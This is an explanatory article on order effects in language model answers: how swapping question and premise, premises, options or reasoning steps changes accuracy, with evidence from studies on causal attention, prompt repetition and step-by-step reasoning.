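# Order effects in language model answers: does reward tuning make a model indifferent to the order of question and premise?

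## What is an order effect, and why might reward tuning be expected to remove it?

An order effect is a change in a language model's answer, or in the probability of that answer, when the same content comes in a different order. A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It produces an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model generates is the response.

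A simple prompt consists of a question and a premise, which is the information the answer should be based on. The premise can be a passage, a fact or a rule, and many papers call it the "context". Either the question or the premise can come first.

> *Premise-first:* The village library opens on Sundays and stays shut on Mondays. Does the village library open on Sundays?
>
> *Question-first:* Does the village library open on Sundays? The village library opens on Sundays and stays shut on Mondays.

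The right answer is "yes" in both versions, and a good model should answer both easily. The example is useful because background knowledge suggests "no". Many village libraries close on Sundays, so a model that made little use of the premise would tend to give that answer.

For any answer *a*, the size of the order effect is a difference between two probabilities:

Δ(*a*) = p(*a* | premise, question) − p(*a* | question, premise)

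The vertical bar means "given", and the items after it are listed in the order they appear in the prompt. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 in the premise-first version and 0.70 in the question-first version (these figures are invented). The order effect on "yes" is then 0.25, but a user who always received the most likely answer would see "yes" both times. If the second figure were 0.40, the most likely answer would change. For any other rearrangement, the order effect is p(answer | prompt) minus p(answer | reordered prompt). *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) applies this to pairs of survey questions, subtracting the probability of "yes" when a question comes first from the probability when it comes second.

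The definition only makes sense if reordering preserves the meaning, and often it doesn't, as when the events of a story are shuffled. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) discarded every problem whose sentences could not be reordered without changing the correct answer when they built the set of reordered arithmetic problems for *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*.

### Five kinds of order

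Five kinds of order can vary in an exchange with a model: the order of the question and the premise, of several premises, of successive questions, of the options in a multiple-choice question, and of the answer and the reasoning within the response.

The library example swaps the question and the premise. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) made the same swap on four reading-comprehension tests, using 21 models with between half a billion and nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and its four answer options, but 54.54% when it came after them, a drop of nearly 15 percentage points.

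The order of the premises can also vary. "If A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true" together imply that C is true, whatever their order. Chen and colleagues gave models longer problems of this kind and asked for complete proofs. On problems that needed twelve rules, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 96.5% of the time when the rules appeared in the order the proof uses them, and between 76.0% and 84.5% of the time in four other arrangements. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30% to 2% or less. These models date from early 2024, and this kind of order effect seems to have shrunk since. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses different problems, reports that reshuffling the premises changes the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises has a larger effect, lowering the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by a further 9.1 and 11.2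 points.

A model can give the same answer whatever the order of the premises, even though its internal states differ. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, asked for G(F(3)), and shuffled the lines. The more accurate models had internal states that distinguished the orderings more sharply. The rank correlation was 0.86 in one setting and 0.62 in the hardest, where the result became inconclusive after Tao allowed for model size. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports something similar for two-fact prompts such as "Ruby eats the tuna" and "Simon eats the guava". Switching the question from one person to the other shifts the model's internal state in a direction that nearly reverses when the two facts trade places. Indifference to order therefore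 has to mean giving the same answer rather than doing the same computation.

Order effects between successive questions are an old finding about people. Kang recalls a September 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% did so when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Language models have a similar weakness, but the earlier answer, which the model normally writes itself, stays in the conversation as text and becomes part of the prompt for the next question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "yes" or a "no" to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" as the model's own previous reply, then measured how far this shifted its answer to another question about chess.

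Answer options are the easiest things to swap. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini that a son can build a Lego castle from instructions and a daughter can design a Lego garden to go with it, then asked which child is smarter. The model picked whichever child was listed as option (a). With only one trial of each order, the example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. Guan and colleagues consider order independence necessary for reasoning. That seems right for premises and options, but it is less obvious for successive questions, because an earlier question can reasonably bring to mind something relevant to a later one.

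Counting changed answers can mislead, because models usually pick tokens with some randomness and can give two different answers to an identical prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed 0.5–6.2% of the answers of leading models and 25–30% of those of small ones. But about as many of the small models' answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, which the paper takes as a sign of random responding rather than a preference for certain positions. Accuracy can also mislead, because it can stay level while many individual answers change. Some experiments therefore use a consistency rate, which is the share of a question's reordered versions that receive the model's most common answer, averaged over all questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a model that gives the same answer in 18 of them has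 a rate of 75% on that question. The rate doesn't measure correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in every order has a rate of 100%.

The remaining kind of order is within the response, where a model can reason before it answers or answer first and justify afterwards. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual layout of a reasoning model's output as reasoning sentences followed by a final answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a small test by an independent developer, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car needs to be there. With a ten-line prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning, the model was right in 20 trials out of 20. With two versions of a much longer prompt, which also told it to lead with specifics,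 it was right in none and in six. The long prompts differed in far more than answer order, so these results don't isolate its effect. One transcript is more informative, because the response opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then reasoned correctly that the car had to be at the car wash.

But answering first can also improve accuracy. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system for choosing the right statement about an image. Putting the answer before the justification changed 39 of the system's 500 predictions, correcting 29 errors and introducing eight.

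The model produces this last kind of order itself, token by token, as it generates its response, so training can change it directly. A user, or the software that assembles the prompt, sets the other four by deciding where premises, questions and options go. Training can change only what the model does with those orders.

### How models are trained

A language model is first trained on a large body of existing text. At each position, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text, and its continuation of a question may not be an answer. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that might respond to "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the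 capitals of Germany and Italy.

Most of these models use causal attention. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and attention adds information from other tokens to that representation. Under causal attention, a representation can draw only on its own token and the tokens before it. In the premise-first library prompt, the model can therefore use the opening hours when it processes the question. In the question-first prompt, it processes the question without them and cannot revise the result later. The answer comes after both parts in either version, so it can draw on both, but in the question-first version it draws on representations of the question that the model computed before processing the premise.

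Imitation tuning trains a base model to answer prompts. People or other models write good responses to a range of prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses, again one token at a time. Only the response tokens count towards the score, so this stage does not train the model to predict what users will ask.

Reward tuning trains a model on responses it has generated itself. The model responds to a prompt, often several times, a scoring method gives each complete response a number, and training raises the probability of the responses that scored well. This number is a whole-response reward, a single score for the entire text rather than one for each token. Lambert draws the same contrast, calling imitation tuning "a per-token update" and saying that reward tuning from human feedback works at the level of the response. An instruction-tuned model is one that has been through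 imitation tuning, reward tuning or both.

The scores come from two main sources, one of which is human preference. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model, usually an adapted language model, learns from many such comparisons to score new responses. This suits requests like "explain opportunity cost", where clarity and helpfulness matter and no single answer is correct. Training on these scores is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

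The other source of reward is an automatic check. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the check can run the code against a set of tests. A check for the library question would look for "yes". Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

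### The puzzle

Next-token prediction scores each token separately, given the text before it. The two versions of the library prompt are different texts, and nothing in this kind of training ties the model's probabilities after one to its probabilities after the other, so an order effect in a base model is not very surprising. Reward tuning instead scores the finished response. "Yes, it opens on Sundays" is an equally good response to both versions, so we might expect reward tuning to remove the order effect.

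The invented figures from earlier show why reward tuning might be expected to remove the order effect. If "yes" earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the model's average reward is 0.95 on the premise-first prompt and 0.70 on the question-first prompt. The order effect of 0.25 is now also a shortfall in reward, and raising the question-first average to 0.95 would increase the overall average. If training raised both averages to 1, the model would always answer "yes" in either order, and the order effect would be zero.

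This argument has a gap, because each score rates one response to one prompt without comparing the two orders. A developer who trains only on premise-first prompts, for example, gets no scores for question-first ones. A response can deserve the same reward in both orders even if the model is more likely to produce it in one of them.

Whether reward tuning removes an order effect also depends on the type of question. Anyone can check "Does the village library open on Sundays?" against the premise, and only one answer earns the reward, so a model with a perfect average in both orders must give the same answer in both. "Should the village library open on Sundays?" is a question of opinion, and a reward model could give the same high score to a thoughtful case for opening and a thoughtful case against it. A model could then argue for Sunday opening whenever the opening hours came first and against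 it whenever they came last, and it would have the largest possible order effect without losing any reward. The question about the two children and their Lego is of this type, since nothing in the prompt settles which child is smarter.

On questions of opinion, a model could score perfectly and still show an order effect, unless the scoring happened to favour one side. On questions with a checkable answer, a perfect score in both orders would remove the effect, but real models don't score perfectly, and they may score lower in one order than in the other.

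## Why does the answer change when the question comes before the premise?

When a question has a checkable answer, an order effect can appear as lower accuracy in one of the two orders. Ok and Lee measured this loss on four multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score 25%: one of logic puzzles from the Chinese civil service examination, one of science questions, and two of English comprehension questions from Chinese middle and high schools. In both orders, the prompt ended with the same request for a letter from A to D. Ok and Lee counted the most probable letter as the model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

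Average accuracy was 69.26% with the premise first and 54.54% with the question first, but the gap varied widely between tests. Accuracy fell from 74.32% to 49.57% on the middle-school questions and from 69.48% to 48.76% on the high-school ones. It fell only from 94.16% to 86.89% on the science questions and from 39.08% to 32.94% on the logic puzzles. All 21 models had a lower average with the question first, by 10.0 to 18.6 points. Ok and Lee point out that the two school tests have longer passages than the other two. Passage length can't fully explain the differences, because the high-school passages are longer than the middle-school ones but have the smaller gap. A model that knows some science can also answer many of the science questions without the passage, which limits how large the gap can be.

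The effect also appears when models have no answer options to choose from. Ok and Lee gave ten of the models questions about Wikipedia passages and let them answer freely, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its words overlapped with a reference answer. The average was 61.18 with the passage first and 49.53 with the question first. Because many question-answering systems put search results in the prompt, Ok and Lee also tried prompts with five passages, only one of which held the answer. The scores were then 39.88 with the passages first and 24.74 with the question first. Order also affected a much stronger commercial model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. With its thinking mode off, it scored 87.35% on the multiple-choice tests with the premise first and 75.50% with the question first.

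Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) had already found this pattern in *It Is Not About What You Say*, which tested older models on three sets of reading questions. Four models averaged 49.90% with the passage first and 36.44% with the question first. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, went from 33.3% to 64.5% on one set when the passage moved to the front. On a set of deliberately difficult questions, however, GPT-J and GPT-2 Large did about one point better with the question first, and in a further test MPT-7B Instruct scored 25.0% with the question first and 13.0% with the premise first. Some of the overall gap may exist because the question-first prompts ended with the passage and gave no cue for an answer, so a base model could have continued the passage instead of answering. Ok and Lee's prompts avoid this problem because they end with the same request in both orders.

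### What causal attention prevents

Ok and Lee attribute the gap to causal attention, in which each token can use only itself and the tokens before it. Suppose the library question comes first, followed by two options, (A) yes and (B) no, and then the opening hours. The model computes its representations of the options with access to the question but not the opening hours, so only background knowledge could favour one option, and it favours "no". At the last token of the prompt, the model can use the whole prompt to choose a letter, but its representation of "(A) yes" still doesn't take the opening hours into account.

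When the premise comes first, the model's representation of each option can already reflect how well the evidence supports it. At the last token, the model then only has to select the option that fits.

The restriction has a simple mathematical form. Let P, Q and O stand for the premise, the question and the options, let h(O) stand for the representations of the options, and let *f* be the computation the model performs. Then:

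Premise-first: h(O) = *f*(P, Q, O)

Question-first: h(O) = *f*(Q, O)

The premise doesn't appear in the second line, so in a question-first prompt:

I(h(O); P | Q, O) = 0

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The equation means that, for a given question and set of options, the option representations contain no information about the premise. If the library switched to opening only on Mondays, these representations would not change. In the premise-first order, they can contain information about the premise. Ok and Lee conclude that with a question-first prompt, all the matching of evidence to options has to happen at the last token, in a single step.

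### Unfamiliar prompts and forgotten options

Ok and Lee also considered whether models handle question-first prompts badly because they saw more premise-first prompts in training. They reasoned that instruction tuning should then widen the gap, since its prompts tend to put the passage first, but the gap was about the same in base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They also put five solved question-first examples at the start of the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 54.54% to 57.63%, still far below the premise-first score.

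This evidence is indirect, because Ok and Lee didn't train a model equally on both orders and then measure the gap. Passages may come before questions throughout the text that base models learn from, in which case both versions of a model would have the same bias. Five examples are also a weak substitute for training, although the smallest Qwen3 model gained 11 points from them.

Shaier and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence on familiarity by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Question-first prompts had only slightly higher perplexity on average (19.81 against 19.07), and the differences didn't track accuracy. On one set of questions, Llama 2 had slightly higher perplexity on the premise-first prompts, yet it answered 58.1% of them correctly, against 46.3% of the question-first prompts. This counts against a simple version of the familiarity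 explanation, but a model could predict the text of a prompt well without having had much practice at answering from it.

The other explanation is that the model loses track of the options because a long passage separates them from the answer. But when Ok and Lee asked models to repeat the options word for word, the models succeeded 94.7% of the time in question-first prompts and 93.5% in premise-first ones, so the options were still available. The test doesn't show that a model fully uses the options when choosing an answer, because a request to repeat an option directs the model to it and an ordinary question doesn't.

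### Models without the restriction

If causal attention causes the gap, a model whose tokens can draw on later parts of the prompt should have little or no gap. Ok and Lee tested several such models. Flan-T5 processes the prompt with two-way attention before generating an answer. BERT and its relatives also use two-way attention, but fill in missing words instead of generating text. Dream generates text by diffusion, filling in and refining a block of tokens together, and its tokens can draw on later ones within the block. For comparison, FalconMamba has no attention but still processes text strictly from left to right.

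| Models | Can prompt tokens draw on later ones? | Premise-first (%) | Question-first (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 models with causal attention | No | 69.3 | 54.5 | 14.7 |
| FalconMamba 7B, instruction-tuned | No | 74.0 | 55.2 | 18.7 |
| Flan-T5, four sizes | Yes | 68.0 | 65.7 | 2.3 |
| Dream 7B, instruction-tuned | Yes, within a block | 79.6 | 78.1 | 1.5 |
| BERT and relatives, six models | Yes | 21.7 | 21.7 | 0.0 |

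The main comparison is between gaps of 14.72 points for causal attention, 2.30 for Flan-T5 and 0.02 for the BERT group. The BERT gap is very weak evidence because those models score below the 25% expected from guessing, and changing the order can't do much harm to a model that already can't do the task. Flan-T5 and Dream are more informative because they can do it. FalconMamba's large gap suggests that the cause is strict left-to-right processing in general, of which causal attention is one form.

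These models differ in their training data as well as their design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of attention direction. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) came closer by fine-tuning the same eight Qwen and Llama models twice, once with causal attention and once with two-way attention over the prompt. The models were trained on questions that require facts from several documents. Two-way attention raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 58.05% to 62.96%. It also made the order of the documents matter less. Putting the relevant documents in the reverse of the order needed for the reasoning lowered the model's accuracy by 2.36 points with causal attention and 1.45 points with two-way attention.

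This experiment varied the order of documents, so it bears only indirectly on the order of question and premise. Two-way attention also didn't always reduce the effect of order. For Qwen2.5 3B, the loss from reversing the documents grew slightly with two-way attention, from 1.37 to 1.74 points. Huang and colleagues also found that, compared with the original document order, the largest Flan-T5 model did about two points better when the documents followed the order of the reasoning and about two points worse when they reversed it. Two-way attention therefore doesn't make a model indifferent to the position of tokens, even though it lets every token draw on every other.

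### Changing the representations directly

Ok and Lee also intervened inside the models. In premise-first prompts, they blocked the option tokens from drawing directly on the passage, as the question-first order does. Average accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.46%, well below the 54.54% for ordinary question-first prompts. This gap suggests that in some models the block did more than imitate the question-first order.

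The ten Llama and Gemma models average about 67% when the premise comes first, 55% with the block and 53% when the question comes first, so blocking one connection reproduces nearly the whole effect, as the explanation predicts. But nine of the eleven Qwen models fell to around the level of guessing on most of the tests. Qwen2.5-3B answered 24.5% of the science questions correctly with the block, compared with about 93% when the question comes first. The block seems to have disrupted these models in some other way, and they account for much of the 26.8-point average.

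The reverse experiment copied option representations from a premise-first run into a question-first run of the same item, in the middle and later layers. This should help if the problem is that the options lack information about the passage, and average accuracy did rise by 6.0 points. Here the families differed in the opposite way. Qwen3-4B gained 16.6 points, but none of the six Llama models gained more than 1.5, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 5.6. The later layers may not have been able to use the copied representations, because they came from a different prompt with the options at different positions. Even so, the Llama results from this experiment give the explanation almost no support, although those from the other experiment do support it.

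The simplest intervention was to repeat the options after the passage, which requires no change to the model. The model can then use the passage when it processes the second copy. All 21 models improved, by an average of 8.2 points, which closes a little over half of the gap. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering also narrowed the gap. The results show more clearly that repetition helps than why it helps, because repetition also moves the options next to the answer, which might itself improve accuracy.

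Two other results fit the explanation less well. The gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A, but only 9.9 when it was option D. Ok and Lee suggest that the gap is smaller for D because D is nearest to the passage. But neither option's representation includes the premise, so causal attention alone gives no reason to expect a difference. Perhaps models tend to choose the last letter when uncertain, which would keep their accuracy higher when D is correct.

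In some cases, models use the premise passage even when it comes after the question, but less effectively than when it comes first. On the open-ended Wikipedia questions, models averaged 49.53 with the question first and 17.26 with no passage. Gemini scored 75.50% with the question first and 66.43% without the passage. Deleting the passage from question-first multiple-choice prompts made little difference to the average score of the main group of models, and Ok and Lee conclude that those models had failed to use it. The Wikipedia and Gemini results show that this is too strong as a general claim.

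### Why the question-first order does worse

Causal attention limits what the model can use in both orders. In a premise-first prompt, the model processes the premise without seeing the question, so it can't single out the relevant sentences. In a question-first prompt, the premise tokens can attend to the question and the options, and the model could do some of the matching there, before the last token. Ok and Lee's equation doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the representations of the options. Causal attention can therefore explain why the two orders give different results, but it can't alone explain why the question-first order usually gives worse results.

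Models that answer questions about images offer a good test of order effects. They process an image as hundreds or thousands of tokens in the same sequence as the text, so the image acts as the premise. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in five of these models, counting a group of related items as correct only if the model got every one right. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% with the image first and 27.0% with the question first.

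Abhinandan and colleagues found that placing a question before the image changes how the model represents the image. In one example, which asked whether an adult was chasing a child, parts of the image that had been associated with words like "boy" and "running" became associated with "ahead" and "chase". The model still gave the wrong answer. When it chose an answer, its attention to the question peaked at 0.068, compared with 0.148 when the question came last. They conclude that the question helps the model process the image, but that the model then uses the question too little because it is so far back in the prompt.

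The attention figures come from 150 items that the model got right in one order and wrong in the other, so they probably exaggerate the usual difference. A second experiment used 250 items chosen without regard to the result. Cutting the direct connection between the answer position and the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last, but had no measurable effect when the question came first. This supports their account, although the order effect in this sample was only 1.2 points before the connection was cut.

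Distance might also explain part of what Ok and Lee found, including the benefit of repeating the options next to the answer. But it can't easily explain why the gap almost disappears in Dream, where question-first prompts put the question just as far from the answer. The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't yet show how much each contributes. Among the five image models, Gemma-3-27B had no order effect on the strict test, at 23.2% question-first and 22.6% image-first. It is the largest of the five and the only one with two-way attention within images, and either could be the reason.

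A model's familiarity with an order may also affect its answers. Abhinandan and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the image and the question twice each. It scored 37.4% when each image came before its question and 35.4% when each question came before its image. The model is trained with images first, and the researchers suggest it may learn to handle other orders if its training includes them.

### Repeating the prompt

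Repeating the whole prompt can remove the restriction without choosing between the orders, because the second copy of each part can draw on the first copy of every other part. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this in February and March 2025 on seven widely used models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long gave no improvement, so length alone wasn't the cause. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, which fits the explanation, because without repetition the model processes the options before it has processed the question. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition mostly made no difference.

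One of their tasks shows how putting the premise first can lower accuracy. The prompt lists fifty names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21.33% of the time when the prompt appeared once and 97.33% of the time when it appeared twice. The model processes the first copy of the list before it reaches the question about position, but it can use that question when it processes the second copy.

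On ordinary reading questions, by contrast, processing the passage without the question seems to lower a model's score only a little. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) started from premise-first prompts and added a copy of the question before the passage, so that the model could process the passage with the question already in its context. This gave no significant improvement across five models and three reading tests. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, scored 63% on one test with or without the extra question. Processing the question and options without the passage, however, lowers scores a lot, and this difference would help to explain why premise-first prompts usually do better on reading tests.

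Repeating a question helps more when the original prompt puts the question first. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 27.0% to 35.0% when Abhinandan and colleagues added a second copy of the question after the image, almost matching its image-first score. Adding up to 120 tokens of padding didn't help, and a short cue in place of the full question raised the score much less. The researchers cite decades-old reading research that found a similar effect in people, who understood a passage better when a question was asked both before and after it than when it was asked only before or only after.

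Newer models still benefit modestly from repetition. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated both the image and the question for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model's average score rose, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. When they instead put the question first, the average scores of the Qwen and Gemma models they tested fell by 2.1 to 6.3 points. The prompts allowed the models to reason before answering, which may be one reason the differences are small.

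Some of the benefit of repetition may come from extra computation rather than a second look at the premise. In some models, putting a blank image between two copies of the question improved reasoning more than repeating the question alone, even though a blank image adds no information. Zhang and colleagues found that the model stores information about the original image and question in its representations of the blank image and uses it later.

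### When question-first works better

If a model can use the question to decide what to keep from a premise, putting the question first should help most when the premise is long and mostly irrelevant. There is some evidence for this. *Ref-Long* (2025), a test that gives models many documents at once, found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did better with questions after the documents, but the 70-billion-parameter version did better with questions before them. Most of the models in Ok and Lee's experiments are closer in size to the smaller version. *Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini did particularly well with the question first on 64,000-token prompts, in a task that required combining two sentences from different places. Its best score there was 44%, and related tests in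 the same paper used only 25 questions per setting, so a few lucky answers could account for the advantage.

These exceptions show that a model's design doesn't determine the direction of the effect. The two Llama models both use causal attention, yet they do better with opposite orders.

### Can a model overcome the restriction?

As long as a model uses causal attention, training can't put information about the premise into the representations of tokens that come before it. But Ok and Lee note that their equation limits these representations, not the final answer. The last token can draw on the whole prompt in either order, so a model that was good enough at matching evidence to options at that point could answer equally well in both orders. The models they tested don't answer equally well in both, and it remains an open question whether different training would help.

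Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, show that a model's answers can change a great deal while its causal attention stays the same. The three models they tested were 6 to 26 points more accurate with the image first. For each test item, they computed the model's answer probabilities in the image-first order, then adjusted its parameters in a few small steps to bring the question-first probabilities closer to them. They restored the original parameters before the next item. On one test, five steps raised InternVL2-8B's question-first accuracy from 35.5% to 61.5%, almost equal to its original image-first accuracy of 61.6%.

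The method uses the model's own image-first answer to each item, but never the correct answer. When Gupta and Gandelsman trained the model only towards its single most likely image-first answer, the method worked nearly as well, reaching 60.9%. The adjustment may therefore be copying that answer to the question-first order without making the model better at using a premise that comes after the question. They discarded each adjustment after one item, so the experiment didn't test whether it would also improve the model's answers to new questions.

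## Does reasoning before the answer remove the effect?

A model that answers immediately has to match the premise to the question at the last token of the prompt. If it reasons first, it can do the matching over many more tokens. Suppose the library prompt puts the question first, and the model begins its response with "The library opens on Sundays, so (A) is right." This sentence comes after the whole prompt, so causal attention lets the model use the question, the options and the opening hours together at every token of it. The model can then use the sentence when it gives its final answer.

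In the earlier notation, with R for the reasoning:

Premise-first: h(R) = *f*(P, Q, O, R)

Question-first: h(R) = *f*(Q, O, P, R)

The premise now appears in both lines. The model can also restate the options as it reasons, which repeats part of the prompt after the premise. This may be why Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt mostly made no difference when models reasoned step by step.

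Reasoning could remove the order effect, but it isn't guaranteed to, because a model can still compute different things from two lines that list the same parts in different orders.

### How far the gap narrows

Ok and Lee added "Let's think step by step" to their multiple-choice prompts and again measured the gap between the two orders, for their 21 open-weight models and for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

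| Models and test | Gap when answering immediately (points) | Gap when reasoning first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, middle-school English | 24.75 | 11.34 |
| Open models, high-school English | 20.72 | 9.95 |
| Open models, science | 7.27 | 5.26 |
| Open models, logic puzzles | 6.14 | 3.32 |
| Open models, average | 14.72 | 7.47 |
| Gemini, average | 11.84 | 1.97 |

The gap in the open models seems to halve when they reason before answering, but the scoring also changed. Ok and Lee had to extract the answer letter from the generated text instead of taking the most probable letter. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell further with the premise first (by 11.2 points, to 58.11%) than with the question first (by 3.9 points, to 50.64%).

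Some of the lost accuracy may come from responses that never reached a readable answer. Ok and Lee give a limit of 16 output tokens for all their experiments, and if it applied here, the models had room for about one sentence of reasoning. A drop in accuracy can also shrink the gap by itself. If both orders had lost the same share of their correct answers, about 16%, the gap would have fallen to 12.4 points. It fell to 7.5, so reasoning probably helped, but "half" is not a reliable measure of how much.

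The Gemini result is cleaner because Ok and Lee extracted the answer letter from generated text both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the gap shrank by five-sixths. They suggest that a stronger model makes better use of the extra tokens, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one strong model.

### The steps of reasoning have an order too

A model has to write its reasoning one step at a time, and each step needs particular premises. Take three rules about the library:

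> 1. If it is Sunday, the library is open.
> 2. If the library is open, the café is open.
> 3. If the café is open, the car park is open.

Suppose the library is open on Sundays (rule 1), the café is open whenever the library is (rule 2), and the car park is open whenever the café is (rule 3). A model is told that it is Sunday and asked whether the car park is open. If it works down the list, it needs only one pass when the rules are in the order 1, 2, 3. In the order 2, 1, 3, it needs two passes. It can apply only rule 1 on the first, because it doesn't yet know that the library is open when it reaches rule 2, and it applies rules 2 and 3 on the second. The order 3, 2, 1 takes three passes. A model that works backwards from the question can handle that order in one pass, going from the car park to the café, then to the library, then to Sunday.

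Every reasoning token can attend to all three rules, so causal attention is not an obstacle here. But the model may use the next rule in the list instead of the one the proof needs. If it uses rule 3 too early, it may write "the café is open, so the car park is open" before it has any grounds for concluding that the café is open.

Chen and colleagues built their logic test from chains like this. Each problem lists facts and rules about invented properties, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asks for a proof of a conclusion that follows from them. They wrote 200 problems for each proof length from four to twelve rules. They presented each problem in five orders, from the order of the proof to its reverse, and with zero, five or ten irrelevant rules, for a total of 27,000 prompts. They counted a response as correct only if every step was valid.

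All four models did best when the rules appeared in the order the proof used them. GPT-4-turbo did worse on the reordered twelve-rule problems described earlier even though it reasoned step by step. The success rate of PaLM 2-L, a Google model of the same period, fell steadily as the rules moved further from proof order, from 88.0% to 57.5% at the exact reverse. GPT-4-turbo generally did better with a full reversal than with a partial shuffle, as one would expect if it sometimes worked backwards. Adding irrelevant rules made the order effect larger.

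Many of the errors were invented facts, as in the café example. The share of responses that failed this way rose from 8.5% in proof order to 30.0% in reverse order for PaLM 2-L, and from 1.5% to 12.5% for GPT-4-turbo. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to use rules in the order they appear. The strict scoring matters because a response can invent a fact and still reach the right conclusion. GPT-4-turbo wrongly denied the conclusion in at most 10.5% of cases in any order, so a test that checked only the final answer would probably have found a much smaller effect.

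Their other test, R-GSM, uses 220 arithmetic word problems of five to eight sentences, each in its original order and in a new order that keeps the last sentence in place. In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The problem mentions only afterwards that he lost 10 bills on the way home. He lost them before spending any, so he goes from 50 bills to 40 and then to 20, which is $400. Tripling that gives $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. The response that Chen and colleagues print subtracts the 10 bills at the end and gets 290.

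| Model | Original order (%) | New order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1 | 85.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3 | 51.8 |

These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering. Chen and colleagues had a program try different orders until one made a model fail, then used that order if it preserved the problem's answer. The test shows that harmful orders exist for many problems, but it is weaker evidence of how common those orders are.

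### Putting the premises in the order of the solution

If models tend to use premises in the order they appear, putting them in the order the solution uses them should help. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *The Curse of Verbalization*. They first had GPT-4o predict the output of programs in Befunge, an obscure programming language whose programs can run from right to left. GPT-4o did best when the program ran only from left to right, the order in which the model receives the tokens.

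For the mathematics problems, GPT-4o listed the given facts in the order the reference solution uses them, then rewrote each problem with the facts in that order or in reverse. The rewriting step used only this list, so that nothing else from the solution could leak into the problem. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Each model attempted each problem up to 15 times.

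Listing the facts in solution order raised the share of problems that GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved in most of their attempts, on every test they took. Reverse order mostly lowered that share, but by less, and in two cases raised it slightly. The difference isn't surprising, because Zhou and colleagues had chosen problems whose facts were already out of solution order. Solution order also suggests which fact to use first, and part of the improvement may come from that hint rather than from removing an obstacle.

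They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, whose training leads it to write long reasoning before it answers. It was more likely to solve a problem at least once when the facts were in solution order, but the share of problems it solved in most attempts barely changed. The benefit was no larger under a tight limit on reasoning length. If a bad order mainly made the model go through the premises more times, as in the library example, a tight limit should have made that order more harmful.

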